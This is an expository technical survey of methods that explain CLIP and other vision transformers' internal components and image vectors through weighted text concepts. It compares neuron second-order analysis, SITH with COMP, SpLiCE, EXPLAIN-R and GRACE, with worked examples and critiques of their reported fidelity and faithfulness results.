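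Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, take a route between the two. They follow a neuron's output into each later attention head and from there straight to the final image vector, ignoring all longer paths. For an image I, this second-order effect is

$$\phi(I)=\sum_{\text{later heads }h}\Big(\sum_i a_{h,i}(I)\,p_i(I)\Big)\,P\,W_h\,w$$

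Here p_i is the neuron's activation at position i (a patch or the class token), and a_{h,i} is the attention weight that head h gives this position when it updates the class token. The vector w is the neuron's fixed output vector, W_h is the matrix that head h applies to its input, and P is the projection into the joint space. Only the part in brackets depends on the image, so each later head contributes a fixed vector scaled by an amount that varies with the image.

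The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, although a neuron can influence where later heads attend. It also leaves out interactions between neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge both omissions.

They tested the analysis on a small, 12-layer version of OpenAI's CLIP. Mean-ablating the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while mean-ablating their indirect effects reduced it to 52.3%. They attribute the difference to other neurons compensating. The largest drops came from layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the strongest direct contributions.

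Two further findings make it feasible to describe a neuron in words. The first is that each neuron matters for few images. Mean-ablating a neuron's second-order effect on most images changed accuracy little if the effect was kept for the images where it was largest. Removing it only for the 100 images with the largest effects lowered accuracy significantly. From these results, a neuron's effect is estimated to be significant for less than 2% of images.

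The other finding is that one direction is enough to represent a neuron. From about 5,000 ImageNet training images, Gandelsman and colleagues selected those with the largest effects for a given neuron and computed the first principal component r. They then approximated the effect as

$$\phi(I)\approx x(I)\,r+b$$

where x(I) is a single number for each image and b is a constant vector. Using this approximation for all neurons in a layer hardly changed accuracy. The first component accounts for only 48.2% of the variance of the second-order effects in layer 9 (for indirect effects it is 11.0%), so about half of the variation seems to make little difference to ImageNet's classes. It could still matter for distinctions that ImageNet does not test.

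### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Once a neuron has a single direction, describing it is a sparse decomposition of one vector. Gandelsman and colleagues use orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm from signal processing. The algorithm keeps track of a residual, the part of the vector that the selected texts don't yet explain, which at the start is the whole vector. It then repeats three steps:

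1. Add the text whose dot product with the residual is largest in absolute value.
2. Recompute the weights of all selected texts by least squares, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the original vector.
3. Subtract this sum from the original vector to get the new residual.

Unlike TextSpan, the algorithm describes one vector, and it returns a weight for each text. The weights can be negative. To see what this allows, take the toy vocabulary without "round" and try to describe pure roundness, (0, 1). The dot products are 0 for "red" and 0.6 for "red apple", so the algorithm picks "red apple" with weight 0.6. The residual is (−0.48, 0.64). Its dot product with "red" is −0.48, so the algorithm adds "red", and the least-squares step gives

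$$(0,1)=1.67\times\text{"red apple"}-1.33\times\text{"red"}$$

The reconstruction is exact, and it makes sense because a red apple without the red is something round. The negative weight corrects for the redness that "red apple" added; it doesn't mean that the direction is opposed to redness. When many entries overlap, a negative weight in a real decomposition may be the same kind of correction.

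Gandelsman and colleagues tried describing each neuron with 4 to 128 texts, drawn from either a vocabulary of common English words or one of sentences about ImageNet classes. With 128 texts, the reconstructed directions nearly matched the original classification accuracy. The published examples show the top four texts. For neuron 4 of layer 9, these are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", all with positive weights. "Closings" probably relates to schools closing because of snow. For neuron 2914, they are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which the neuron has the largest effect include cars and boats. The researchers conclude that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several, often unrelated concepts.

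The signs also need care because two descriptions of the same neuron can have opposite signs. Neuron 974 has positive weights for "runners" and "races" and a negative weight for "dolphin". When the neuron is described in sentences, it has a negative weight for a photograph taken during a race and a positive weight for the silhouette of a hammerhead shark. The two descriptions agree if all the signs in one are flipped. This is probably because a principal component has no preferred sign, so r and −r are equally valid. The decomposition therefore shows that races and sea animals lie at opposite ends of the direction, but one has to look at the images to find out which end activates the neuron.

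### SITH and the weights of a head

Gentile and colleagues object that TextSpan gives one list of descriptions for a whole head without identifying which internal feature encodes which concept, and that the list depends on the images. If the images include no examples of a concept, the head's outputs won't vary along it, and TextSpan may mislabel the head. Their alternative, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), works on the weights.

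A head's attention weights change with every image, but it always multiplies what it reads by the same value-output matrix (the W_h in the formula for neurons). Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, writes this matrix as

$$W=\sum_{i}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T},\qquad\text{so an incoming vector } x \text{ produces}\qquad \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

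Each part has a reading direction u, a writing direction v and a strength σ, the singular value. If the incoming vector has a large component along u, the head writes a large amount of v. Within a head, the reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. The large version of CLIP has 64 such parts per head, or 4,096 in its last four layers.

Gentile and colleagues focus on the writing directions because these affect the final image vector directly. They pass each one through the encoder's last normalisation step and projection into the joint space. They then subtract the image and text averages to reduce the modality gap, as Bhalla and colleagues do for whole images. The subtraction is less clearly justified here because a direction that a head writes in, unlike an image vector, might not contain the average of all image vectors as a component.

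Matching pursuit labels the result better than the simplest method, which is to list the vocabulary entries with the highest cosine similarity. Gentile and colleagues illustrate the simpler method's weakness with a direction that represents a red apple and a vocabulary that contains only "red" and "apple". The closest entry captures half of the meaning, and in a large vocabulary the next few entries are likely to be near-synonyms of it. After matching pursuit picks "red", it searches for an entry that explains what "red" does not.

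They use non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, which allows only positive weights, so that each concept counts as an ingredient. This restriction can make the description less accurate. In the roundness example, the algorithm picks "red apple" and then stops with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the target, because "red" could help only with a negative weight. In practice, the needed word is less likely to be missing from a vocabulary as large as ConceptNet.

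Their own algorithm, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), changes the selection step. If r is the residual and S the set of texts already chosen, the score of a candidate t is

$$\text{score}(t)=r\cdot t+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}t\cdot s$$

The first term is the match with the residual. The second is the candidate's average similarity to the entries already chosen, multiplied by a number λ that the user sets. The first pick has no earlier entries to compare with, so only the match counts. If the first pick was a shade of red and λ is 0.3, a candidate about winter with a residual match of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.1 to the first pick scores 0.23. A second shade of red with a residual match of 0.12 and a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.30, so it is chosen. If λ were zero, the winter candidate would be chosen instead, and COMP would be identical to non-negative matching pursuit.

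The resulting descriptions are often closely related. The strongest writing direction of head 8 in layer 23 is described as 0.31 × "pink red", 0.16 × "red telephone" and smaller amounts of "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". Another head yields "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". TextSpan could only have labelled head 8 with a broad theme such as colour, whereas SITH separates its red direction from its purple and blue ones.

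Some of the words fit only by association. A blue direction of the same head includes an entry about Facebook, whose logo is blue. In a larger version of CLIP, Gentile and colleagues label a direction "the letter S", but its entries include "csps", "sds" and "stps", strings that happen to contain the letter. A person supplied the final label, as with TextSpan.

The reading directions are harder to interpret, and their labels are probably less reliable. In head 8 of layer 23, one part has a reading direction labelled "orange" and a writing direction labelled "purple", and another pairs "yellow" with "blue". Taken literally, these labels mean that the head moves the image vector towards purple when it encounters orange, which would be strange for a colour detector. SITH names a reading direction using a projection that the model applies only to its final output, but the direction belongs to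 the head's input. Gentile and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason reading directions are harder to reconstruct.

### Fidelity against coherence

Gentile and colleagues judge a description by its reconstruction fidelity and its coherence. Reconstruction fidelity is the cosine similarity between the original singular vector and the one rebuilt from the description, measured after mapping the rebuilt vector back into the residual stream, where the head writes. Coherence is how well the selected concepts fit together, which GPT-5-mini rates from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (all pointing to one meaning).

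They compared three ways of selecting 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts for each writing direction in the last layer:

- Taking the most similar entries gave very coherent lists but poor reconstructions, and longer lists barely improved them.
- Non-negative matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors well, but its lists were disjointed even at five concepts.
- COMP, with λ between 0.2 and 0.4, kept most of the fidelity and much of the coherence.

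The pattern was the same in the three layers before the last, though both scores were lower in earlier layers. No method reconstructed all the vectors perfectly, even with 50 concepts. Gentile and colleagues suspect that some singular vectors contain information that no human concept expresses. When they replaced the last layer's singular vectors with COMP's reconstructions, zero-shot accuracy fell negligibly on several benchmarks.

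Matching pursuit works against coherence because the least-squares step after each pick removes from the residual whatever the chosen texts can explain. A near-synonym of a chosen text then matches little of what remains, so the algorithm picks something different. COMP's second term makes near-synonyms viable choices again.

This makes the lists easier to read, but it also weakens coherence as evidence. The language model is given the selected words and their weights, not the singular vector, so it rates whether the words agree, and COMP selects words partly because they do. If a direction mixes two concepts, non-negative matching pursuit will tend to return both, while COMP may return several versions of the stronger one. The neuron study treated lists such as "yacht" and "cabriolet" as a discovery about neurons, whereas Gentile and colleagues treat disjointed lists as a defect of the algorithm.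 Either can be correct in a given case, and the fidelity score helps to tell which, because a coherent description with low fidelity has left something out.

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary because changing the sign of both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged, so the decomposition might return either v or −v. If a description uses only positive weights, the description of v doesn't apply to −v, which the head writes whenever the incoming vector points away from u. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the corresponding pair of directions is equally valid, and if they are close, small changes to the model's weights can rotate the pair. A description of one singular vector is therefore most meaningful when its singular value is well separated from the others.

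### What the methods need and what they describe

| | TextSpan | Second-order analysis | SITH with COMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The variation in one head's outputs | The main direction of one neuron's effect | One direction in which a head can write |
| Images needed | A large collection, for the head outputs | About 5,000, to find the direction | None for the direction itself |
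| Selection rule | Highest variance | Best match with the residual | Best match plus similarity to earlier picks |
| Weights | None, only an order | Positive or negative | Positive |
| Length in the main experiments | 10 to 60 | 4 to 128 | 5 to 50 |

Gentile and colleagues call SITH "data-free", which is nearly true. Its correction for the modality gap uses the average image vector over CC12M, a public collection of about 12 million captioned images. SITH still depends on data much less than TextSpan does, because it uses the same average for every head.

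Methods that use weights and methods that use images also answer different questions. A singular value measures how strongly a head would respond to a given input, but that input may hardly ever occur. Gentile and colleagues note that the actual contribution of a writing direction also depends on the attention weights and on how well the incoming vectors line up with the reading direction. TextSpan measures what a head does on a particular set of images, and ranks a property highly if the head's outputs vary a lot with it in that set. To study how a model treats medical scans, for example, one would want head outputs for medical scans. To find out whether a head can write something that a dataset doesn't contain, one has to look at the weights.

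### Models without a matching text encoder

All these methods rely on the text encoder that CLIP's image encoder was trained with. Many image encoders were trained without one. DeiT learned only to classify ImageNet images, and DINO learned from images without any labels or captions. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) describes the parts of such encoders by mapping them into CLIP's joint space.

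Their procedure first splits the encoder's final vector into the contributions of its components. For architectures more complicated than CLIP's, doing this by hand would require a new derivation each time, so their program works backwards through the record of the model's computation until it reaches steps that are not linear. It then learns a separate linear map f_i for each component's contribution c_i, by minimising

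$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\;v_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\big\|f_i^{T}f_i-I\big\|$$

where v_CLIP is CLIP's vector for the same image, I is the identity matrix and the expectation is over images. The first term makes the translated contributions add up to something close to CLIP's image vector. This alone would leave a lot of freedom, because many different sets of maps produce the same sum, and a map could exaggerate a feature that hardly matters in its component. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation, which preserves lengths. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that if the maps are to preserve the relative sizes of features, both within a component and between components, each must be a rotation or reflection, up to a common scale factor. Training requires images but no labels.

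After translation, TextSpan can describe each component with CLIP's text encoder. DeiT is a rare case where these descriptions can be checked, because its own classifier has a vector for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan with these vectors to get ten reference classes per component, then ran it on the translated components with CLIP's text vectors for the class names. On average, 18.5% of the descriptions matched exactly. The figure was 8% with one shared map for all components and 15.5% with separate maps but without the second term. Choosing ten classes at random would give about 1%.

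The translation therefore preserves some of each component's role, but most individual words change. For one component, the reference list consisted of household items and interiors, such as "wardrobe", "bathtub" and "dining table". The translated list kept "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen", but added "snorkel", "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier". Counting only exact matches is strict, since "filing cabinet" is a reasonable substitute for "medicine cabinet". Still, a reader with only the translated list would have trouble recognising the theme. Even better maps would be trained to match CLIP's vector, so if DINO encodes something that CLIP ignores, nothing in the training would lead them to give it a fitting text direction.

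Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that many components share the same feature, and that in the larger models no single component responds strongly to any feature. They therefore prefer scores to labels. A user names a feature and gives examples, such as "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern" for patterns. The score measures how closely a component's contribution follows the whole image vector across many images, within the space spanned by those texts. Rankings by this score correlated at 0.53 to 0.85 with rankings based on how well each component's match with the texts tracks CLIP's own match with them. Both rankings use the same translated contributions and the same text encoder, so comparing them can't reveal errors in the translation.

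A generative language model already has a vector for every word or word fragment it can produce, so no translation is needed. These vectors form its unembedding matrix, which it uses to choose the next token from its final internal vector. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses this matrix as the vocabulary for describing attention heads, both in Mistral-7B, a text-only model, and in the language-model part of systems such as LLaVA that also accept images. For images, it averages a head's outputs over the image patches.

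Their algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, is closely related to TextSpan. It selects one set of tokens for all samples, but gives each sample its own weights, which it recomputes by least squares after every pick. It picks the token with the largest sum of absolute dot products, whereas TextSpan uses the variance. The difference can change which word comes first. In the toy example, "red" and "red apple" would tie at 6 under the sum, but not under the variance, because squaring gives the two large outputs more influence. In Mistral-7B, one head's top tokens were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". Another's were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", which Basile and colleagues label "Politics".

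Basile and colleagues also start from a topic, such as colours, and search for the heads that match it. They restrict the vocabulary to a list of words for the topic and rank all heads by the share of their variance that those words explain. This avoids reading hundreds of lists describing individual heads. However, the result depends on the words supplied, and they warn that an incomplete or noisy list can bias the selection towards the wrong heads.

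## Describing a single image with a few vocabulary words

A photograph has only one final vector, so methods like TextSpan, which rely on variation, can't be used. The remaining option is a sparse decomposition, which approximates that vector as a weighted sum of a few word vectors. SpLiCE (2024) solves for the weights separately for each image and needs no training. EXPLAIN-R (2025) and GRACE (2026) train a model to produce the weights. They differ in how they find candidate words for an image and in what the rebuilt vector has to match.

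### The problem that SpLiCE solves

Let z be the image vector, C the matrix whose columns are the text vectors of the vocabulary (all scaled to length 1), and w the list of weights. Bhalla and colleagues start by asking for the shortest list of words that comes close enough to the image:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|w\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos(z,\,Cw)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

Here ‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights and ε is the error that the user tolerates. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large vocabulary, since there are about 10³⁵ ways to choose ten entries from 15,000. SpLiCE therefore solves an easier problem:

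$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

The new problem replaces the cosine with squared distance, and the number of nonzero weights with their sum (the L1 penalty). It is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best solution. The penalty still produces short lists, because an entry gets a positive weight only if its dot product with the unexplained part of the image reaches λ.

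The dog on the beach from the first section shows what the penalty does.

| λ | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "beach" | Weight of "violin" | Length of the sum | Cosine with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Without a penalty, the solver uses "violin" to make the reconstruction exact, although there is no violin in the picture. A moderate penalty removes "violin" and barely worsens the reconstruction, while a strong one also removes "beach". The penalty also shortens the sum, so SpLiCE scales it back to length 1, but this doesn't restore the proportions between the weights. "Beach" starts with more than half the weight of "dog" and has only about a third at λ = 0.2, so the weights tend to understate the minor contents of a picture.

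Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 words per image, and in their main experiments they set the penalty to give 5 to 20. They base this on one study which found that users understand explanations best when these contain fewer than 32 concepts, and on linguistic studies in which participants describe a thing with up to 20 properties. This research is about people, so it doesn't establish whether 20 words are enough to describe a crowded street scene.

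SpLiCE excludes negative weights because a negative amount of a concept rarely means anything, even for words with clear antonyms. For example, a negative weight on "old" does not mean "new". If CLIP encoded antonyms as opposite directions, their cosine similarity would be near −1. Across 71 pairs, it averaged 0.72, or 0.14 after subtracting the average text vector. The similarity between a word and the same word preceded by "not" was even higher, averaging 0.87 before the subtraction and 0.61 after.

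With only positive weights, a reconstruction must lie inside what Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) call a concept cone in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the reconstructions came slightly closer to the originals, but the selected words agreed less well with the words in human captions. This comparison somewhat favours positive weights, because people rarely mention what a picture lacks.

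The resulting lists can reveal features of both the data and the model. For one COCO photograph, the words included the text on a sign. The average decomposition of ImageNet's monarch butterfly images gave a high weight to "lilac flowers", and when the researchers looked at the validation set, they found that nearly half of its monarch images show purple flowers.

### Correcting for the modality gap

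An uncorrected image vector lies outside the cone of the text vectors, so SpLiCE moves both sets of vectors before solving the problem:

1. Subtract the average image vector, estimated on COCO's training images, from the vector to be described, and scale the result to length 1.
2. Subtract the vocabulary's average text vector from every text vector, and scale each result to length 1.
3. Solve for the weights.
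4. Scale the weighted sum to length 1, add the average image vector back, and scale once more.

After the second step, the text vectors point in all directions around their common centre, so positive combinations of them can reach much more of the space. Before centring, the average cosine similarity on COCO was about 0.3 between two images or between two captions, and near zero between an image and a caption. After centring, all three averages were zero. The last step returns the rebuilt vector to the region where CLIP's image vectors lie, so it can be used in place of the original.

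To check whether subtracting an average also removes content, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image vector and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "closeup". They conclude that centring removes little beyond the information that the image is a photograph. That seems right for everyday photographs like those in COCO, the dataset used to compute the average. But chest X-rays all differ from that average in much the same way, so the same few words would probably appear in every X-ray's decomposition.

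Adding the average image vector back to a reconstruction also raises the baseline for its cosine similarity above zero. If two image vectors typically have a cosine of 0.3, the average of all the image vectors has a length of about √0.3, or 0.55, which is also its typical cosine with a single image. A reconstruction that used only this average and no words would therefore score about 0.55.

Centring remains common. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses it when translating the vectors of other vision models into CLIP's joint space. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, leaving it out worsened zero-shot accuracy, reconstruction fidelity and agreement with captions. But centring only shifts the two sets of vectors, so any differences in their orientation or shape remain.

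### Whether the lost part is noise

SpLiCE preserves predictions much better than it preserves vectors. Bhalla and colleagues report the following zero-shot accuracies with 20 to 35 words per image, using a version of OpenCLIP with 512-dimensional vectors.

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VOC 2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

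The cosine similarity between original and rebuilt vectors was low by comparison, often no better than with a vocabulary of random vectors. The proposed explanation is that CLIP's vectors contain both meaning and non-semantic "noise", such as the effects of lighting and camera orientation. SpLiCE would keep the meaning, which classification needs, but discard the noise, and losing the noise would lower the cosine similarity.

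Zero-shot accuracy is too narrow a test to show that what the reconstruction loses is noise. The prediction depends only on which class name scores highest, and therefore only on the differences between the class names' text vectors. STL10 has ten classes, so at most nine of these differences are independent, and a reconstruction could be wrong in the other 503 of the 512 dimensions without changing any prediction. The lost part may well be noise, but it could also be information that doesn't help distinguish the ten classes.

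Some of what the decomposition leaves out is certainly meaningful. On ImageNet, accuracy rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary, so the original vectors must have contained information about dog breeds and bird species that the 15,000 words did not capture. The boundary between meaning and noise is also unclear in their examples. They note with approval that the decompositions include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", which describe how someone took or processed the picture. SpLiCE evidently keeps such properties when the vocabulary has a word for them.

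The pairing of properties with objects is a clearer case of meaning that zero-shot accuracy can't register. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes from the CLEVR dataset. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on CLIP's final image vector to name the colour of a given object in a two-object scene. The probe was right for 96% of test images, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours. When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right in 56% of cases, barely above chance.

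The image vector thus records which object is red, but comparison with text hardly uses this information, so a reconstruction could lose all of it and still classify images just as well. SpLiCE probably loses most of it, because a sum of single words can't express which color belongs to which object. A phrase like "red cube" could help, but the vocabulary's filter may have removed it.

Koishigarina and colleagues made the pairing accessible to text by training a linear transformation of the text vectors, using captions in which they had swapped the properties. This means that the modality gap between image and text vectors involves more than the shift that centring corrects.

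The result with random vectors is also a problem for the explanation. If meaning made up most of an image vector, 15,000 real words should reconstruct it more closely than 15,000 random directions do. Either meaning makes up a small share of the vector, or the words leave out much of that meaning.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. They argue that SpLiCE's reconstruction error is a substantial loss of information and harms zero-shot classification. They also propose a statistical test for structure, based on the idea that pure noise has no preferred directions. They rotate each vector at random, which destroys any preferred directions, and check whether the original set differs from the rotated ones. CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photographs differed clearly, but its vectors for images of white noise did not, with p-values of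 0.62 and 0.81 on the two statistics they used. Applying such a test to what SpLiCE leaves over after decomposing real photographs would address the noise explanation directly, because preferred directions in the remainder would make that explanation hard to defend.

A low cosine similarity is a sign that a word list may be incomplete, even when accuracy on one benchmark is good, but it doesn't make the list wrong. Later users of the method have tolerated low similarity. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026), which applies SpLiCE to vectors that represent places on the globe, also says that perfect recovery is not the goal and accepts a cosine "substantially above 0" as reasonable.

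### EXPLAIN-R

Hoang-Xuan, Wei and colleagues introduced EXPLAIN-R in *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (2025). EXPLAIN-R trains a surrogate representation, made up entirely of named concepts, to behave like CLIP's vector when compared with text, rather than to reconstruct that vector.

The method first uses BLIP-2, the captioning model that also supplied its vocabulary, to determine which concepts are present in an image. BLIP-2 writes several captions for the image, and the evidence for a concept is its relative frequency in those captions. If nine out of ten captions mention a dog and two mention sand, "dog" starts with much more evidence than "sand", and "violin" starts with none.

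Training then adjusts how the concepts combine. For every image i and text j in a batch, the surrogate z̃ should satisfy

$$\cos(\tilde z_i,t_j)\approx\cos(z_i,t_j)$$

This largely avoids the modality gap, because the surrogate can lie anywhere in the joint space as long as its similarities with texts match those of CLIP's vector. For the same reason, the surrogate need not preserve anything that comparison with text doesn't use, such as the pairing of colours with objects. The explanation consists of each concept's contribution to the surrogate.

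### GRACE

Peirone and colleagues object to both approaches. In their view, solving a separate problem for each image, as SpLiCE does, ignores how concepts relate across images and may encourage shortcuts. EXPLAIN-R depends on an outside model to detect concepts. Their method, GRACE, takes its evidence from CLIP itself and learns one decomposition for all images:

1. Compute the cosine similarity α between the image vector and every text vector in the vocabulary.
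2. Multiply each similarity by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small MLP computes from the image vector.
3. Turn the results into weights with a softmax, a function that makes them all positive and makes them sum to 1.
4. Add up the text vectors with these weights and apply an orthogonal map Q, which is a rotation or reflection.

The gates are meant to stop synonyms from spreading the weight over many near-duplicates. Peirone and colleagues sorted the LAION vocabulary into 120 clusters. With the gates, the 25 strongest concepts for an ImageNet class typically came from 16 of these clusters, compared with 9 without them.

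GRACE uses the map Q to correct for the modality gap, since Q can rotate the text cone towards the image cone. A rotation preserves all angles between text vectors, so "dog" stays as close to "puppy" as before. A more general map could fit the images better, but it could also bring unrelated concepts together. Peirone and colleagues compared four options on video, using 700 concepts and a newer encoder called Perception Encoder.

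| Map applied to the concepts | Retrieval accuracy (%) | Prediction faithfulness (%) | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.93 | 67.08 | 0.539 |
| Orthogonal | 81.35 | 77.86 | 0.510 |
| Any linear map | 81.33 | 79.94 | 0.483 |
| MLP | 81.12 | 80.37 | 0.479 |

Retrieval accuracy is the share of text queries for which the rebuilt vectors pick out the right clip from five different videos. The last column gives the correlation between how similar two videos' weights are and how alike people rate the videos. With a freer map, the rebuilt vectors behave more like the originals, but the weights agree less with people's ratings. GRACE's orthogonal map is a compromise between the two.

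The training loss does not ask each rebuilt vector to coincide with its original. It has two main terms:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i-\log\frac{e^{\tilde z_i\cdot z_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}\;+\;\big\|\tilde Z\tilde Z^{T}-ZZ^{T}\big\|^2$$

The matrices Z and Z̃ hold the original and reconstructed vectors of a batch, scaled to length 1, and τ is a temperature. The second term compares the pairwise similarities among the originals with those among the reconstructions. If two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in CLIP, their reconstructions should have about 0.8 as well. The second term is not enough by itself, because rotating all the reconstructions together leaves their pairwise similarities unchanged. The first term ties the reconstructions to the originals by requiring each one to be closer to its own image than to the others in the batch.

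Two further terms affect the weights. One encourages putting most of the weight on a few concepts. The other encourages similar weights for images in the same category and different weights for images in different categories. This second term requires category labels, which are ImageNet's classes for photographs and labels such as "cooking" for videos.

A softmax never returns exactly zero, so every word in the vocabulary receives some weight, and a short list of words covers most of the total only if the weights fall off quickly. With the 2,139-word video vocabulary, the 50 strongest words held 73% of the total, so a list of the top ten leaves out more than a quarter of it.

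The weights agree better with human judgements of video similarity than CLIP-style scores do. With the larger vocabulary, the correlation was 0.563, compared with 0.509 for SpLiCE's weights and 0.517 for the unmodified encoder. Peirone and colleagues believe that the concepts filter out noise. The category labels may also have helped. By far the largest gain over the unmodified encoder, from 0.444 to 0.563, was for similarity of location, and a label like "cooking" is a strong clue to where a video was filmed.

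Other methods also learn a single map for all images. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) learns one matrix with a column for each concept. It multiplies both the image vector and the class names' vectors by this matrix to score images and classes on the same concepts. Each image needs only one matrix multiplication.

### How the three compare

Peirone and colleagues tested SpLiCE, EXPLAIN-R and GRACE on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Food101 is a collection of photographs of dishes, and Flowers102 of flowers. All figures are percentages.

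| | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet faithfulness | Food101 faithfulness | Flowers102 faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.92 | – | – | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.91 | 51.33 | 51.80 | 26.12 |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.77 | 50.19 | 45.81 | 16.59 |
| GRACE | 48.04 | 60.15 | 66.83 | 41.78 |

Even the best of the three changes CLIP's prediction for about 40% of ImageNet's images. SpLiCE loses 19 percentage points of accuracy here, a much larger drop than Bhalla and colleagues report on easier datasets.

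EXPLAIN-R has the highest ImageNet accuracy but the lowest faithfulness. Faithfulness matters more for explaining CLIP, because an explanation of a model should reproduce its mistakes. GRACE agrees with CLIP on 60.15% of images but is correct on 48.04%, so the two give the same wrong answer on at least 12% of images. The same subtraction gives at least 8% for SpLiCE. It gives no minimum for EXPLAIN-R, which is correct slightly more often than it agrees with CLIP.

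The ImageNet comparison favors EXPLAIN-R and GRACE, which trained on ImageNet's images and used a vocabulary mined from captions of those images. GRACE also used the class labels. SpLiCE had no training and used a general web vocabulary. The results on food and flowers are fairer in this respect, since none of the methods had trained on those datasets. GRACE has a clear lead there, and EXPLAIN-R falls behind SpLiCE.

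The methods also use different numbers of words. GRACE gives some weight to every vocabulary entry. Peirone and colleagues tuned SpLiCE's penalty to a "reasonable" level, which gave averages of 42.2 and 37.9 words on two video datasets, but they don't report an average for the image tests. Comparing the methods at an equal number of words, for example by keeping each method's top 20 and setting all other weights to zero, would be more informative for anyone who plans to read the word lists.

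### Caption evidence and image evidence

GRACE and EXPLAIN-R differ in both their evidence and their training objective, so the comparison above can't show which difference matters. Peirone and colleagues separated the two by changing only EXPLAIN-R's evidence. In the modified version, a concept counts as present if its text vector is among the closest to CLIP's image vector, and as absent otherwise. BLIP-2 is not used to describe the image.

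| Dataset | Performance, captions | Performance, image | Faithfulness, captions | Faithfulness, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.77 | 52.51 | 50.19 | 67.72 |
| Food101 | 45.86 | 55.65 | 45.81 | 61.03 |
| Flowers102 | 15.51 | 26.67 | 16.59 | 35.00 |
| Flickr30k | 45.67 | 37.78 | 44.48 | 47.14 |
| COCO | 44.22 | 35.16 | 46.72 | 51.34 |

Performance means accuracy for the first three datasets. For Flickr30k (another collection of captioned photographs) and COCO, it means how often the first caption retrieved for an image is correct. Faithfulness rose on all five datasets and on the two video datasets that Peirone and colleagues also tried. On ImageNet, EXPLAIN-R with image evidence beats GRACE on both measures. Much of GRACE's advantage over the original EXPLAIN-R therefore seems to come from the source of the evidence, although GRACE's objective still does better on food, flowers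 and retrieval.

Captions helped with retrieval, probably because they bring in information from outside CLIP. BLIP-2 processes the photograph, not CLIP's vector. On COCO, the surrogate with caption evidence finds the right image for a caption about as often as CLIP does (47.42% against 47.48%), but their first choices agree in only 39.68% of cases. The surrogate therefore finds the right image for at least 7% of captions where CLIP does not. When Hoang-Xuan and colleagues trained on COCO itself, the surrogate retrieved the correct caption first for 58.03% of images, compared with 51.90% for CLIP. Training on the same kind of data may explain part of that gain. Still, a representation that outperforms CLIP is a doubtful guide to what CLIP's vector contains.

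When the evidence comes from captions, a concept that the captioner, BLIP-2, never mentions can't appear on the list, even if CLIP encodes it strongly. For example, captions of a street scene might well omit the text on a sign, which SpLiCE found to be prominent in CLIP's vector. Training determines only how much each mentioned concept contributes to imitating CLIP.

When the evidence is an image, the concepts are those CLIP associates with it, including some that aren't in the picture. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how CLIP's similarity scores can be high for an absent concept when its usual context is present. SpLiCE gave "doll" a high weight for ImageNet's kimono class, although every photograph in it shows a real person. In GRACE's decompositions, "tokyo" is the strongest concept for rickshaws. These words misdescribe the photographs,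 but they may correctly reflect what CLIP associates with them. GRACE's result could also come from its gates, which were trained on ImageNet's class labels and could favour a word simply because it helps to group the rickshaws together.

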